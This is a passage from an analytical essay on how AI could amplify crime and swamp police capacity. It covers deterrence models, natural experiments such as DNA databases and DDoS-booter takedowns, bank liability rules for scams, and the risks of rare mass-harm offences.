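England and Wales have more than four million household frauds a year, so fraud there looks much more like the high outcome than the low one. If so, AI would add to an existing problem, as in the move from 724 offenders to 887, rather than cause a sudden jump from almost nothing. The tipping point matters more for crimes that few people now attempt. A new tool that reached many people in the same week could push such a crime past its tipping point before police could respond.

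A low crime rate can also lead governments to cut the capacity that keeps it low. If nobody in the example offends, the capacity for 20 cases goes unused, and a government might reduce it to five. Crime would not rise at first, but the tipping point would fall from 276 offenders to 53. *Myopic deterrence policies and the instability of equilibria* describes the same trade-off, in which spending less on deterrence leaves a low-crime society more exposed to random shocks.

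### Linking offences to one person

In the example, one case covers all of one person's frauds, which is possible only if police can tell that the same person committed them. If they can, each offender's risk stays at *K*/*n* even when everyone commits more offences.

Without such links, each person's risk stays almost the same if everyone commits twice as many frauds, because each fraud is half as likely to lead to punishment but each person has committed twice as many. Suppose 724 people commit two frauds each and police solve 20 of the 1,448 at random. The chance that police solve a given fraud is 1.4%, and the chance that they catch a given offender at least once is 2.7%, almost the same as before. If only one person doubled their output, that person's risk would roughly double.

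Linking crimes to the same offender saves police forces from duplicating each other's work and gives them more evidence, which affects how many cases succeed. It also affects sentences, because a court can sentence someone only for the offences that prosecutors can attribute to them. Tabarrok assumes that punishment rises faster than the time a person spends on crime, which would be impossible if police could not connect the crimes.

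The next table shows three possible results when AI doubles everyone's frauds.

| Situation after frauds double | People punished a year | Cost of punishment | Tipping point | High outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police link the frauds and sentences double | 20 | £200,000 | 276 people | 724 people |
| Police link the frauds but sentences stay the same | 20 | £100,000 | 113 people | 887 people |
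| Police can't link the frauds and half as many cases succeed | 10 | £100,000 | 53 people | 947 people |

In the first row, the heavier sentence cancels out the larger gain, so the number of offenders does not change, though they still commit twice as many frauds. The halving of successful cases in the third row is an assumption, and the true effect of unlinked reports could be smaller or larger. But it is fairly clear that they reduce successful cases, because they take more work and give investigators less evidence.

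Linking reports can also weaken one kind of deterrence. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* distinguishes absolute deterrence, where fear of punishment keeps someone from ever committing a type of crime, from restrictive deterrence, where it makes them commit less of it. If police choose at random which offenders to investigate, and the sentence is the same for ten frauds as for 100, a fraudster has no reason to stop at ten. AI makes this worse because the other 90 take little effort. Police can restore the incentive to stop by investigating the longest series of linked reports first, so that each extra victim raises the offender's risk of being investigated.

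### Concentrating enforcement on a few people

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) uses two people, Al and Bob, to explain a remedy for swamping that needs no permanent increase in capacity. Following a rule costs each person $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $7.50. That is less than the $10 cost of following the rule, so both break it.

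Now the authorities announce that if both offend, they will punish Al. Al is certain to pay $15 if he offends, so he complies. Bob is then the only possible offender and would be certain to be punished, so he complies too. The authorities can still punish only one person, but they no longer need to punish anyone.

The method also works on the 1,000 potential fraudsters. Before AI, police could choose 200 of them at random and promise to deal with them first. Even if all 200 offended, 20 cases would give each a 10% risk and an expected cost of £10,000, so none of them could profit. Once they stopped, police could add a second group of 200 on the same terms. All 20 cases would then be available for the other 600, more than the 15 needed to remove a high-offending outcome in a group of that size, so offending would collapse among them too, even though police had never named them.

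After AI doubles the gains from crime, police who can handle 20 cases can deter only 100 people at a time, and they would need to add seven groups before the rest gave up. Targeting groups in stages still works, but each stage takes time, and everyone outside the chosen groups can keep offending in the meantime.

A temporary increase in capacity can achieve the same result, and a large increase may require fewer extra cases in total than a small one. Starting from 724 offenders before AI, a force that could punish 26 people a year would need its six extra cases a year for 12 years to bring the number below the tipping point, a total of 72. A force that could punish 40 would need its 20 extra cases a year for only two years, a total of 40. Tabarrok cites New York's subway as a real example of a big push. Cleaning a few cars at a time failed to remove the graffiti, but cleaning nearly all of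 them within a short period had more lasting success.

People must know that they are on the list, so *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* stresses direct, personal warnings. Kleiman warns against bluffing, because a threat that police fail to carry out makes their next one less believable. Police therefore have a reason to start with a group small enough that they can keep their word.

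Kleiman points to two American schemes, one for people on probation and one against drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina, as proof that this can work. The criminologist Daniel Nagin is more cautious. He reports in *Deterrence* that later assessments of High Point found much smaller effects than early ones did, and that researchers doubted whether a large city could repeat its success.

Fraud investigators often don't know who the potential offenders are, so they would have trouble drawing up the list. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* proposes Kleiman's approach for insurance fraud, where companies know their customers and can write to them. Against anonymous fraudsters, police could instead announce that they will target a type of offence, for example by promising to pursue everyone who recruits others to receive stolen money. Police would need enough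 capacity to make such a promise credible.

Police can keep referral thresholds secret, as Britain's fraud service does, and still follow Kleiman's approach if they announce which cases they will always pursue and keep quiet about those they usually drop. If they keep everything secret, they lose the deterrent benefit of the announcement.

### If offenders misjudge the risk

The feedback in these models depends on what people believe about the risk of punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes deterrence as a response to the perceived likelihood of punishment, which may differ from the actual likelihood. If all 1,000 people in the example believe the risk is 5% regardless of what the police do, 500 offend before AI and 750 after it. AI still increases crime, but there is no tipping point because new offenders do not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

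In practice, people's beliefs about the risk of being caught probably follow the actual risk slowly and imperfectly. This delays swamping, and may hide it for years if people continue to believe that police catch more fraudsters than they do. It also delays the benefit of a crackdown, so a government that judged extra enforcement after a few months might abandon it just before offenders noticed it. Kleiman makes this point about policy trials in general, and considers offenders imperfectly rational but still sensitive to consequences.

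Online offenders may learn unusually little from each other's arrests. A street dealer sees police take away a neighbour, but a fraudster working alone may never hear that police have caught someone who used the same tool. Publicity about arrests could therefore matter more for deterring online crime.

### People who would not offend anyway

Many people would not commit fraud even if they were certain to get away with it. Akerlof and Yellen (2016) argue in *Gang Behavior, Law Enforcement, and Community Values* that social values matter as much for crime control as harsh punishment and police spending, and that harsh enforcement can backfire if it undermines those values.

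The example is much less alarming if half of the 1,000 people would never commit fraud for moral reasons. That leaves 500 potential offenders, and 12.5 cases a year are enough to remove the high outcome. The existing 20 cases exceed this requirement, so offending always dies out. But if AI doubles the gains from fraud, the requirement rises to 25 cases, and a high outcome of 362 offenders appears, with a tipping point at 138. AI could therefore create a self-sustaining crime problem where none was possible before, even if no one's morals change.

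AI might also weaken the inhibitions that keep some people from committing crimes. Someone who could never deceive a victim over the phone may find it easier to have software do it. None of these models includes this effect, which would enlarge the pool of potential offenders.

### Longer sentences as a substitute

In the example, doubling the cost of punishment to £200,000 has the same effect as doubling police capacity to 40 cases a year. If capacity stayed at 20 cases, a government could remove the high outcome by raising the cost above £125,000 before AI, or above £250,000 after it. A government would be tempted to do this because a new sentencing law needs no extra detectives.

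Becker recognized that if people respond only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is too harsh, and that offenders generally seem to respond more to probability than to severity, which in his model means that they like taking risks.

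Later evidence supports the second point. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later chapter, Nagin finds little sign that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. A careful study in Florida found no clear drop in offending when young people turned 18 and began to face adult penalties. California's "three strikes" law seems to have reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but the cost of imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

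Rasmusen's model suggests one reason why more likely punishment deters more than harsher punishment. Employers pay people with convictions less, so a conviction hurts even if the sentence is light. A 50% chance of a penalty of 4 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 20 have the same average penalty, but the first deters more because it brings five times the risk of a criminal record. Kleiman's reason is that people tend to give too little weight to the distant future, when most of a long sentence would be served.

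The first row of the linking table is too optimistic, because doubling a sentence will not double its deterrent effect. Linking still helps by making more cases succeed.

Certainty of punishment also has limits as a deterrent, at least for fraud. Nagin's evidence is mostly about police whose visible presence prevents crime. He finds only limited evidence that catching people after a crime deters others, and doubts that better investigations raise the risk of arrest much. When German forces arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. The *K* in these models stands for cases that police solve after the crime, and solving them could deter fraud much less than the example assumes. Banks that check payments before releasing them may be more comparable to an officer on the street.

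### How the models compare with real crime rates

The overload theory does not fit American history well. Rasmusen reports that between 1960 and 1980 the number of prisoners per crime fell by 58% while crimes per young person rose by 51%, as the theory predicts. By 1990, prisoners per crime had almost returned to the 1960 level, but crimes per young person were 166% above theirs. If the expected penalty were the main influence on crime, crime should have fallen again. Other things had evidently changed, and Rasmusen suggests that a conviction had come to carry less stigma.

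Fu and Wolpin (2018), in *Structural Estimation of a Becker-Ehrlich Equilibrium Model of Crime*, tested a model with several possible outcomes on property crime in 238 American metropolitan areas. They estimated that Atlanta's crime rate would have been 15% lower if it had reached the same kind of outcome as Philadelphia. But the kind of outcome explained almost none of the difference in crime between Houston and Philadelphia. Self-sustaining crime levels therefore seem to matter in some places, but less than the simple example implies.

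Their simulations also show crime responding less to policing than it does in the example. Increasing police numbers by 20% everywhere reduced crime by 8.2%, about half the 17% fall in the example when capacity rises from 20 cases to 24. In another simulation, 42% more police reduced crime by 21%. In the example, 30% more capacity would eventually eliminate offending, which is clearly unrealistic because real offenders differ in more ways than their possible gains, and some would continue whatever the risk. The simulations cover property crime rather than fraud, so these figures are a check on the example and not an estimate for AI-amplified offenders.

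The assumption of fixed capacity is also too strict over long periods, since governments eventually respond to crime. Tabarrok acknowledges this but thinks the public reacts slowly. To maintain deterrence, capacity must grow as fast as the gains from crime, and planned police funding growth of 1.7% a year in England and Wales would be enough only if AI raised those gains very slowly.

### Offenders abroad

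A fraudster in a country that will not cooperate faces almost no risk, so neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment can deter them much. Such fraudsters can also weaken deterrence at home. Suppose 200 fraudsters abroad target the same victims as the 1,000 people in the example, and police cannot tell where an offender is until they have used a case on them. Each domestic offender's risk then falls from 20/*n* to 20/(*n* + 200).

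Even if nobody at home offends, the first person to try now faces only a 10% risk and an expected cost of £10,000. That is no more than the largest possible gain, so the low outcome is on the verge of collapse, and the high outcome rises from 724 domestic offenders to 800. After AI doubles the gains, 100 fraudsters abroad are enough to bring the low outcome to the verge of collapse. AI translation and voice tools could therefore make British fraudsters harder to deter by helping fraudsters abroad reach British victims.

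Triage can prevent this if staff can recognise foreign cases quickly and with little effort. The risk to domestic fraudsters then returns to 20/*n*, though the fraudsters abroad still face no risk.

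## Natural experiments in detection, disruption and prevention

Natural experiments measure how real people responded to changes in risk, which the deterrence models only assume. In a natural experiment, a new law, a police raid or an accident of timing changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, or changes them abruptly on a known date. Researchers then compare the two groups, or the periods before and after. Nobody assigns people to the groups at random, so the result holds only if the groups were alike in other ways and nothing else important happened at the same time.

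### Making capture more likely

Until 2005, Danish police could add a suspect's DNA to the national database only for the most serious crimes, and only if the investigation needed it. A law passed that May let them add the DNA of anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. By October, the share of charged offenders added to the database had risen from 4% to almost 40%. A man charged in autumn was therefore far more likely to be in the database than a similar man charged in spring.

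Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, compared men charged in the two years before the reform with men charged in the two years after. They left out June to September 2005, when summer holidays delayed the new procedure. Their data covered 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30. The reform raised the chance of registration by 35 percentage points, so they divided the difference in reoffending by 0.35 to estimate the effect of registration on men who would not otherwise have been registered.

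Without registration, about 15.3% of the men committed another crime within a year and were convicted of it. Registration cut this by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. Over three years, it cut the share from 37.5% by 4.7 points, or about an eighth, but this effect was only marginally significant. Registered men still had about 20% fewer convictions over the three years.

A better database also catches more people, which raises convictions and partly hides any fall in crime. The study used laboratory delays to separate the two effects. A DNA match takes up to four weeks, so a charge within three weeks of a crime almost certainly did not come from a database match. Convictions from these fast charges fell sharply, which is evidence that the men committed fewer crimes.

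This gives an elasticity, the percentage change in crime when the chance of detection rises by 1%. Over three years, registration prevented an estimated 0.523 crimes per man out of an expected 1.633, a fall of 32%. It also raised the chance that police would solve a given crime by about 12% of its previous level of 39.9%. Dividing 32 by 12 gives an elasticity of about −2.7.

The same elasticity cannot plausibly hold for fraud in England and Wales, because doubling the charge rate from 0.45% to 0.9% would then cut fraud by about 85%. For their main estimate, Anker and colleagues calculated solution rates without the types of crime that police solve less than 10% of the time, such as bicycle theft, and fraud would fall well below that threshold. The men in the study also knew that police had taken their DNA, whereas an online fraudster may never learn that investigators have a better tool.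 Everyone in the sample lived in Denmark, so the study did not test how someone beyond the reach of Danish police would respond.

The figure for property crime, the category closest to fraud, is even less certain. Its elasticity of −3.2 comes from dividing by a detection effect that was not statistically significant, so the true number could be much smaller.

The study is better evidence about offenders police already know. Registration cut reoffending by 71% among first-time offenders and 30% among the rest, relative to their usual rates. A similar effect among local offenders seems plausible if police could link new online crimes to people they had previously charged, for example through reused accounts or devices. The effect would not extend to AI users with no police record.

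### Hiring more police

Hiring more police is a less direct way to raise the risk of capture. Its effect on crime is hard to measure because cities often hire officers when crime is rising, which can make police appear to cause crime. Chalfin and McCrary (2013) argued in *The Effect of Police on Crime* that bad data on police numbers was the bigger problem. If half of the recorded variation in police numbers is clerical error, a simple analysis will find only about half the true effect.

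After correcting for this in American cities between 1960 and 2010, Chalfin and McCrary (2018), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, estimated that 1% more police reduced crime by about 0.5%, with each crime weighted by its cost to society. Their elasticities were −0.67 for murder, −0.56 for robbery and −0.23 for burglary. The weighted estimate is close to the response in Fu and Wolpin's simulations. Chalfin and McCrary's study is not strictly a natural experiment, but they report that their estimates are similar in size to those from natural experiments.

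If fraud responded to police numbers as burglary does, offsetting 11% annual growth in fraud would take about 57% more police every year. If each 1% increase in police reduced fraud by 0.5%, it would take 23% more every year. Planned growth in police funding in England and Wales is 1.7%.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of policing online, because online fraudsters don't see extra officers on the street. McCrary (2018) also points out in a memo that the estimates are short-run effects, and lists as an open question how much of the effect comes from deterrence and how much from incarceration. Neither deterrence nor incarceration may work on offenders abroad. After the second phase of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against suppliers of malicious software, German police had warrants for 20 people, all of them in Russia, according to heise's *BKA cybercrime situation*.

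### Taking attack services offline

Police who can't arrest an offender may still be able to seize a website the offender relies on. The best measurements of the effect of seizures concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no skill. Many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters let beginners carry out attacks they could not have built themselves, which is what people fear AI will do for other crimes.

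On 14 December 2022, American, British and Dutch police took down 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave in May 2023 took down 11, nine of them for the second time. For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw, so they could count the visits. They also compared four separate counts of attacks.

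Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. Most just changed the ending of their web address. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the 15 booters seized earlier, in December 2018, had a reserve address registered six months before. That address entered the list of the world's million most popular sites within three days of the seizure.

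The sites returned quickly after the takedowns, but their customers were slower to come back. The replacement sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and attacks also fell. The adjusted figures in this table are calculated from coefficients published by Vu and colleagues and account for trends and seasons.

| Count of attacks | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Adjusted change | 95% confidence interval |
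|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy computers) | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −62% to −3% |
| AmpPot (decoy computers) | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −63% to −13% |
| NETSCOUT (a security company), attack type typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −26% to −4% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −20% to −5% |

Christmas may explain part of this fall. The same calculation for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, gives a drop of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in the NETSCOUT data. The other two counts did not drop significantly that year, which is some evidence that the seizures had an effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

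The fall lasted about six weeks at most. A 30% cut for six weeks removes about 3.5% of a year's attacks, so police would need eight or nine equally successful waves a year to keep attacks 30% lower. That looks unlikely, because none of the four counts fell significantly after the second wave. The booters' own totals, the most precise of the four for this wave, rule out a change of more than about 9% in either direction.

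Attacks recovered although the seized booters did not, so existing or new customers must have used other booters. At least a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them. The two largest booters, with over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves of seizures but did not grow unusually fast. Small new services replaced most of the lost attacks. After the 2018 takedown, by contrast, a large surviving booter took over much of the market.

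*Taking Down Booters*, a post on the research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that even short disruptions are worthwhile during school holidays, when attacks are common. It adds that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would also be a success. AI could undo such a success. If a chatbot can write an attack program and explain how to run it, a teenager who can't find a booter could try to attack without one, although he would still need enough computers to generate the traffic.

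Police have continued the takedowns. In April 2026, more than 20 countries seized over 50 web addresses, arrested four people and identified about 75,000 users, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026). In September, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users by one estimate. They had already seized one of its addresses in 2022. Over eight years, the US Justice Department had charged 12 people with helping to run such services and seized more than 100 addresses.

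There are some signs that persistent enforcement is working. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) cites figures from the security company Link11 showing that the number of attacks on European organisations fell by 42% in the first half of 2026. But the strongest attacks reached new highs, partly because offenders had larger networks of hijacked machines. The figures may also reflect changes in Link11's customers, and there is no comparison group. They are consistent with a shift from casual attackers to more capable ones, but they don't establish that one occurred.

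### Ransomware, stolen passwords and deepfakes

Ransomware gangs have recovered quickly too. LockBit, one of the best-known, resurfaced a week after an international police operation against it, called Cronos, as Vu and colleagues note. But a working website is a poor measure of recovery, because a gang also needs partners who trust it and victims who believe that paying will get their data back.

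Germany's interior minister attributed a fall in ransomware attacks to stronger countermeasures, heise reports, and said the removal of 300 servers in the second phase of Endgame had contributed. The share of British businesses reporting a ransomware attack also fell, from 3% to 1%. Neither comparison separates the effect of police action from that of better backups, fewer payments or ordinary year-to-year variation.

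*Opération Endgame* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that another phase of Endgame in June 2026 took hundreds of servers offline, froze €41 million in cryptocurrency and recovered 27 million stolen login details. It targeted three services that supply malicious software, and police also cleaned infected websites, according to *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered* (Fadilpašić, 2026). How many crimes the operation prevented is unknown. Recovering passwords may have the most lasting effect, because a stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, whereas an offender can rent a new server within hours.

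That benefit depends on reaching the owner. When German federal police find an infected computer, they tell the country's information security office, which tells the internet provider, which tells the customer. The customer then has to clean the machine. In mid-2025 the police still had no secure legal basis for cleaning machines automatically, according to heise.

Displacement may be stronger where users are loyal to an activity and can practise it on many sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked non-consensual sexual deepfakes, a crime that depends on AI. After a major website for them closed, with new regulation also approaching, posts and requests on other sites rose and remained higher, in some cases with newly active contributors. One site grew even before the closure, perhaps because users expected it. Growth elsewhere alone does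 not prove that total activity stayed the same, but it is a reason not to judge a closure only by activity on the closed site.

### Warning people before they offend

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts, shown only in the UK, telling people who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Its apparent effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

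The comparison works because people often attack others in their own country, such as opponents in a game. Other changes in Britain could still explain the result, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects. But even a temporary effect would be good value at that price.

During the 2022 takedown, the agency also ran fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. These drew 7,001 visits in about two months, peaked at 1,234 in a day and were mostly inactive about a week later. Officers also visited some users. On Hack Forums, a site popular with beginners, fear of arrest was more common than five years earlier, and the belief that booters were legal had largely disappeared. This change in attitudes may outlast the fall in attacks, though it is difficult to attribute to any one measure.

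By 2026, Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign against booters, had entered what Europol called a "prevention phase". The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) lists search adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results, and warnings written into the records of cryptocurrency payments.

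Warnings should work best on people who don't realise they are breaking the law or think nobody cares. They should work less well on a romance scammer, who knows that deceiving someone out of their savings is a crime. Search adverts will also miss an offender who asks a chatbot instead of a search engine. An AI company could show the warning in the chat when someone asks for help, alongside any refusal.

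### What one arrest prevents

An arrest can reduce crime even if it frightens nobody else, because a detained offender can't continue. This is incapacitation, and its size depends on how active the person was:

crimes prevented = crimes a month × months detained × (1 − share that others replace)

Detaining an offender can prevent more crime if he uses AI, which gives enforcers an advantage. The alleged ringleader in Seoul broke into about 2.5 organisations a month before he used AI agents and about 41 a month afterwards. At those rates, a year in custody would have prevented 30 break-ins before he used AI and about 490 afterwards. Even if other offenders replaced 90% of the later crimes, his detention would still prevent about 49.

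By the same arithmetic, each extra month before an arrest would allow 41 more break-ins instead of two or three. Of the offenders they identified in the Danish data, police charged 80% within three weeks of the crime. Fraud investigations that rely on foreign records rarely move that fast. Arresting one of many beginners also prevents almost no crime if each commits only a single fraud.

Whether someone replaces an arrested offender probably depends on what, if anything, the offender was selling. Vu and colleagues note that individual arrests tend to be ineffective in criminal markets because they help competitors. If police arrest the owner of a booter, the customers still want attacks and will look for another seller. A lone hacker who extorts companies has no customers for a competitor to take over, although other offenders can copy the software and methods.

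A shortage of accounts for receiving stolen money could make it more likely that other fraudsters replace one who is arrested. Suppose a dozen fraudsters compete for 100 such accounts and could use twice as many. If police arrest one of them without closing any accounts, the others can take over those the arrested fraudster used, and the number of frauds may hardly change. Closing the accounts or arresting the person who supplies them would reduce fraud more.

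### Whether security can do what punishment does not

Prevention can reduce crime even when police charge few offenders. Survey estimates of computer misuse in England and Wales fell by 54% between 2017 and 2026, although police charged only 61 offences in the year to March 2025. Punishment that rare can hardly explain the fall, and better security is a more likely cause. Phones and computers now install many updates automatically, email services filter out much malicious software, and more people use two-factor authentication.

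The fall is not a clean natural experiment, because security improved gradually and nearly everywhere. Offenders may also have responded to better security by deceiving computer owners instead of hacking their computers. Computer misuse fell by about one million incidents over the period, while fraud rose by about 1.1 million. The similar numbers don't prove that hackers became fraudsters, since many frauds need no hacking and one person can commit thousands of offences.

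### Making banks and phone companies pay

Rules on who bears fraud losses can give companies a reason to prevent them. Suppose a bank's customers lose £2 million a year to scams, and a new check costing £300,000 would prevent a quarter of that, or £500,000. A bank with no liability gains nothing from buying the check, while a bank that must repay everything gains £200,000 after costs. If the bank receiving the stolen money pays half, the customers' bank saves only £250,000, which is less than the check costs. However, sharing liability also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use.

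Britain, Singapore and Australia chose different rules. The losses in the table are those that banks or victims reported, not survey estimates.

| Country | Rule | Start | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving firms split repayment of most scam transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000 | October 2024 | £460 million in 2023; £451 million in 2024 |
| Singapore | For certain phishing scams, a bank or then a phone company pays if it failed in a listed duty; otherwise the victim does | December 2024 | S$522 million in the first half of 2024; S$456 million in the first half of 2025 |
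| Australia | Banks, phone companies and online platforms face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps against scams; repayment is not automatic | Law passed February 2025 | A$3.1 billion in 2022; A$2.0 billion in 2024 |

The British losses are from scams in which the victim made the transfer. Cases fell by 20% in 2024, but the repayment rule applied only to the last 12 weeks of the year, and many banks had followed a voluntary repayment code since 2019. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the rule, UK Finance reported 8% fewer cases than a year earlier but 12% higher losses. These losses are before repayment, so victims may still have been better off. The figures are good evidence that the rule moved costs from victims to banks but weak evidence that it reduced fraud.

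Singapore's 13% fall came after its rule began, but the rule can't explain most of the fall because it excludes scams in which victims knowingly send the money themselves, such as fake investments. In Australia, losses fell by about a third, the largest fall in the table, before the law existed and without compulsory repayment. A national anti-scam centre had opened in July 2023, and banks and phone companies had begun blocking more payments and messages, perhaps partly because they expected the law.

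Repayment may also have drawbacks. Customers who expect their money back might take less care, and some people may pretend to be victims. The British rule also caps repayment at £85,000, which leaves people with larger losses partly unprotected, and it does not cover payments abroad.

### Stopping the payment or the message

Banks and police can sometimes stop stolen money after the victim has sent it. In 2025, the FBI froze $679 million, only 3.3% of the losses Americans reported to it. If its 58% success rate is a share of the money it tried to freeze, that money totaled about $1.2 billion, or 6% of reported losses. The success rate therefore applies mainly to victims who reported quickly and whose money was still in a bank. It would probably be lower if the FBI tried to freeze every stolen payment.

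Freezing money works best in the first hours, before an offender moves it on. AI could help offenders move it faster, but it could equally help the bank, which controls the system, spot the transfer sooner.

The FBI's Operation Level Up also contacts people who are still paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. By January 2025, it had notified 4,323 people, 76% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimated that the warnings had saved them $286 million, or about $66,000 each. The estimate depends on what the victims would otherwise have paid, and there was no comparison group of unwarned victims. Even so, a warning is likely to help someone who is about to send more money, and it works when the offender is anonymous or abroad.

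Phone companies can also block scams earlier, at the message stage. Singapore set up a register of organisations allowed to send text messages under a name, so that phone companies could block or label texts from impostors. The telecoms regulator reported that scams by text fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But a large wave of texts impersonating one bank, OCBC, peaked in December 2021, so some fall was likely anyway. Total scam losses in Singapore later rose from S$652 million in 2023 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, and many offenders used messaging apps and social media. The register may have substantially reduced text scams while doing much less to reduce fraud as a whole.

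### Who pays for prevention, and who stays free

Critics can fairly object that this approach shifts the burden of policing to people who did nothing wrong. Companies buy the checks and pass the cost on to customers, and the checks delay some honest payments. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If its software catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly stops one in 1,000 genuine payments, it prevents 800 frauds and holds up about 10,000 honest payments. Blocking a payment also leaves the fraudster free to try another victim.

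But crime already imposes costs on victims and companies, and arrests reach too few offenders to remove those costs. Prevention also works against offenders whom police can't identify or extradite. It lowers the gain from crime, and in the earlier deterrence example, halving that gain has the same effect as doubling police capacity. A bank's software can also check twice as many payments without waiting for new detectives, so a rise in offending doesn't weaken prevention the way it reduces the risk of arrest.

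Britain's plans already combine the two approaches. The National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre Annual Report 2025–26* puts disrupting criminals, helping victims early and recovering stolen money alongside work against organised criminals at home and abroad.

The strongest part of the objection is that AI makes it cheap for offenders to try again. If a new filter stops 90% of the messages that used to get through, a fraudster must send ten times as many to reach the same number of victims. Based on cost estimates for personalised phishing, that raises the cost of a delivered message from $3.11 to about $31 for someone writing by hand, but only from 14 cents to $1.40 with AI. The filter would therefore make many handwritten frauds unprofitable but leave many AI frauds profitable.

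Sending more messages is less effective against measures that limit payouts, because it does not let a fraudster's accounts receive more payments. So closing accounts, delaying unusually large transfers and making receiving banks share the loss are likely to work better against fraudsters who use AI than filters alone, at least until offenders find another way to take the money, such as cryptocurrency or payments abroad.

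## Case reports and expert judgement on rare, very harmful offences

Limits on payouts work against fraud because a fraudster has to collect the money, but they don't stop someone who wants to kill many people or shut down a region's hospitals. These crimes are also too rare to measure with police records or surveys, so the evidence is mostly individual cases, small datasets and expert judgement.

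### Why stopping 99% may not be enough

The enforcement ratio counts every offence equally, so it can improve even as more people die. If police stop 50 of 100 attacks that would each kill five people, the other 50 kill 250. If police stop 99 of 100 attacks that would each kill 10,000, their success rate almost doubles, but the one remaining attack kills 10,000 people.

Punishment also comes too late. Jailing a mass murderer does nothing for the first victims, and he may have planned only one attack.

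The chance that anyone succeeds is a better measure. It depends on three numbers:

expected successes a year = capable people × each one's yearly chance of trying × share of attempts that nobody stops

The table uses an invented one-in-a-million chance that each capable person will attempt such an offence in a given year. If *m* successful offences are expected over ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*).

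| Capable people | Attempts a year | Ten-year risk if 90% are stopped | If 99% are stopped | If 99.9% are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

If AI made ten times as many people capable of these offences, police would have to cut the share of attempts they miss to a tenth of its current level to keep the risk the same.

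A good record can also mislead. Suppose 100,000 people are initially capable of an attack, their number doubles every year, and police always stop 99% of attempts. The chance of at least one successful attack is 3% over the first five years and 64% over ten. A government would therefore probably see no disaster in the first five years, and might conclude that its defences were adequate.

In the example, newly capable people are assumed to be as dangerous as the experts before them. They could be more dangerous, because years of scientific training may screen out some unstable people and AI would not, or less dangerous, because most people who could do harm with AI will never think of trying.

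### Whether technology gives individuals the power of groups

This worry predates chatbots. Wittes and Blum argued in their 2015 book *The Future of Violence* that computer networks, biotechnology and robotics were giving more people than ever the means to attack states and private citizens. In a short introduction to the book on Lawfare, also titled *The Future of Violence*, they ask what happens to the liberal state if this continues. Citizens accept limits on their freedom in return for protection, and that bargain weakens if the state can no longer protect them.

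One scenario concerns a man in Nigeria who tricks women and girls into installing software that records them, then blackmails them. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019) explains that the real offender lived in California, where the FBI caught him and he went to prison for six years. In another country he might have escaped. The case is good evidence that one person can harm many others from a distance, but the harm was far less severe than mass killing.

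The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns mass killing. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) summarises it as the claim that some level of technology would put civilisation at high risk of destroying itself unless governance improved enough. In the "easy nukes" scenario, individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. The danger arises when police have little capacity to prevent attacks, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to attack. Bostrom mainly aimed to set out the hypothesis, not to prove it, and Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

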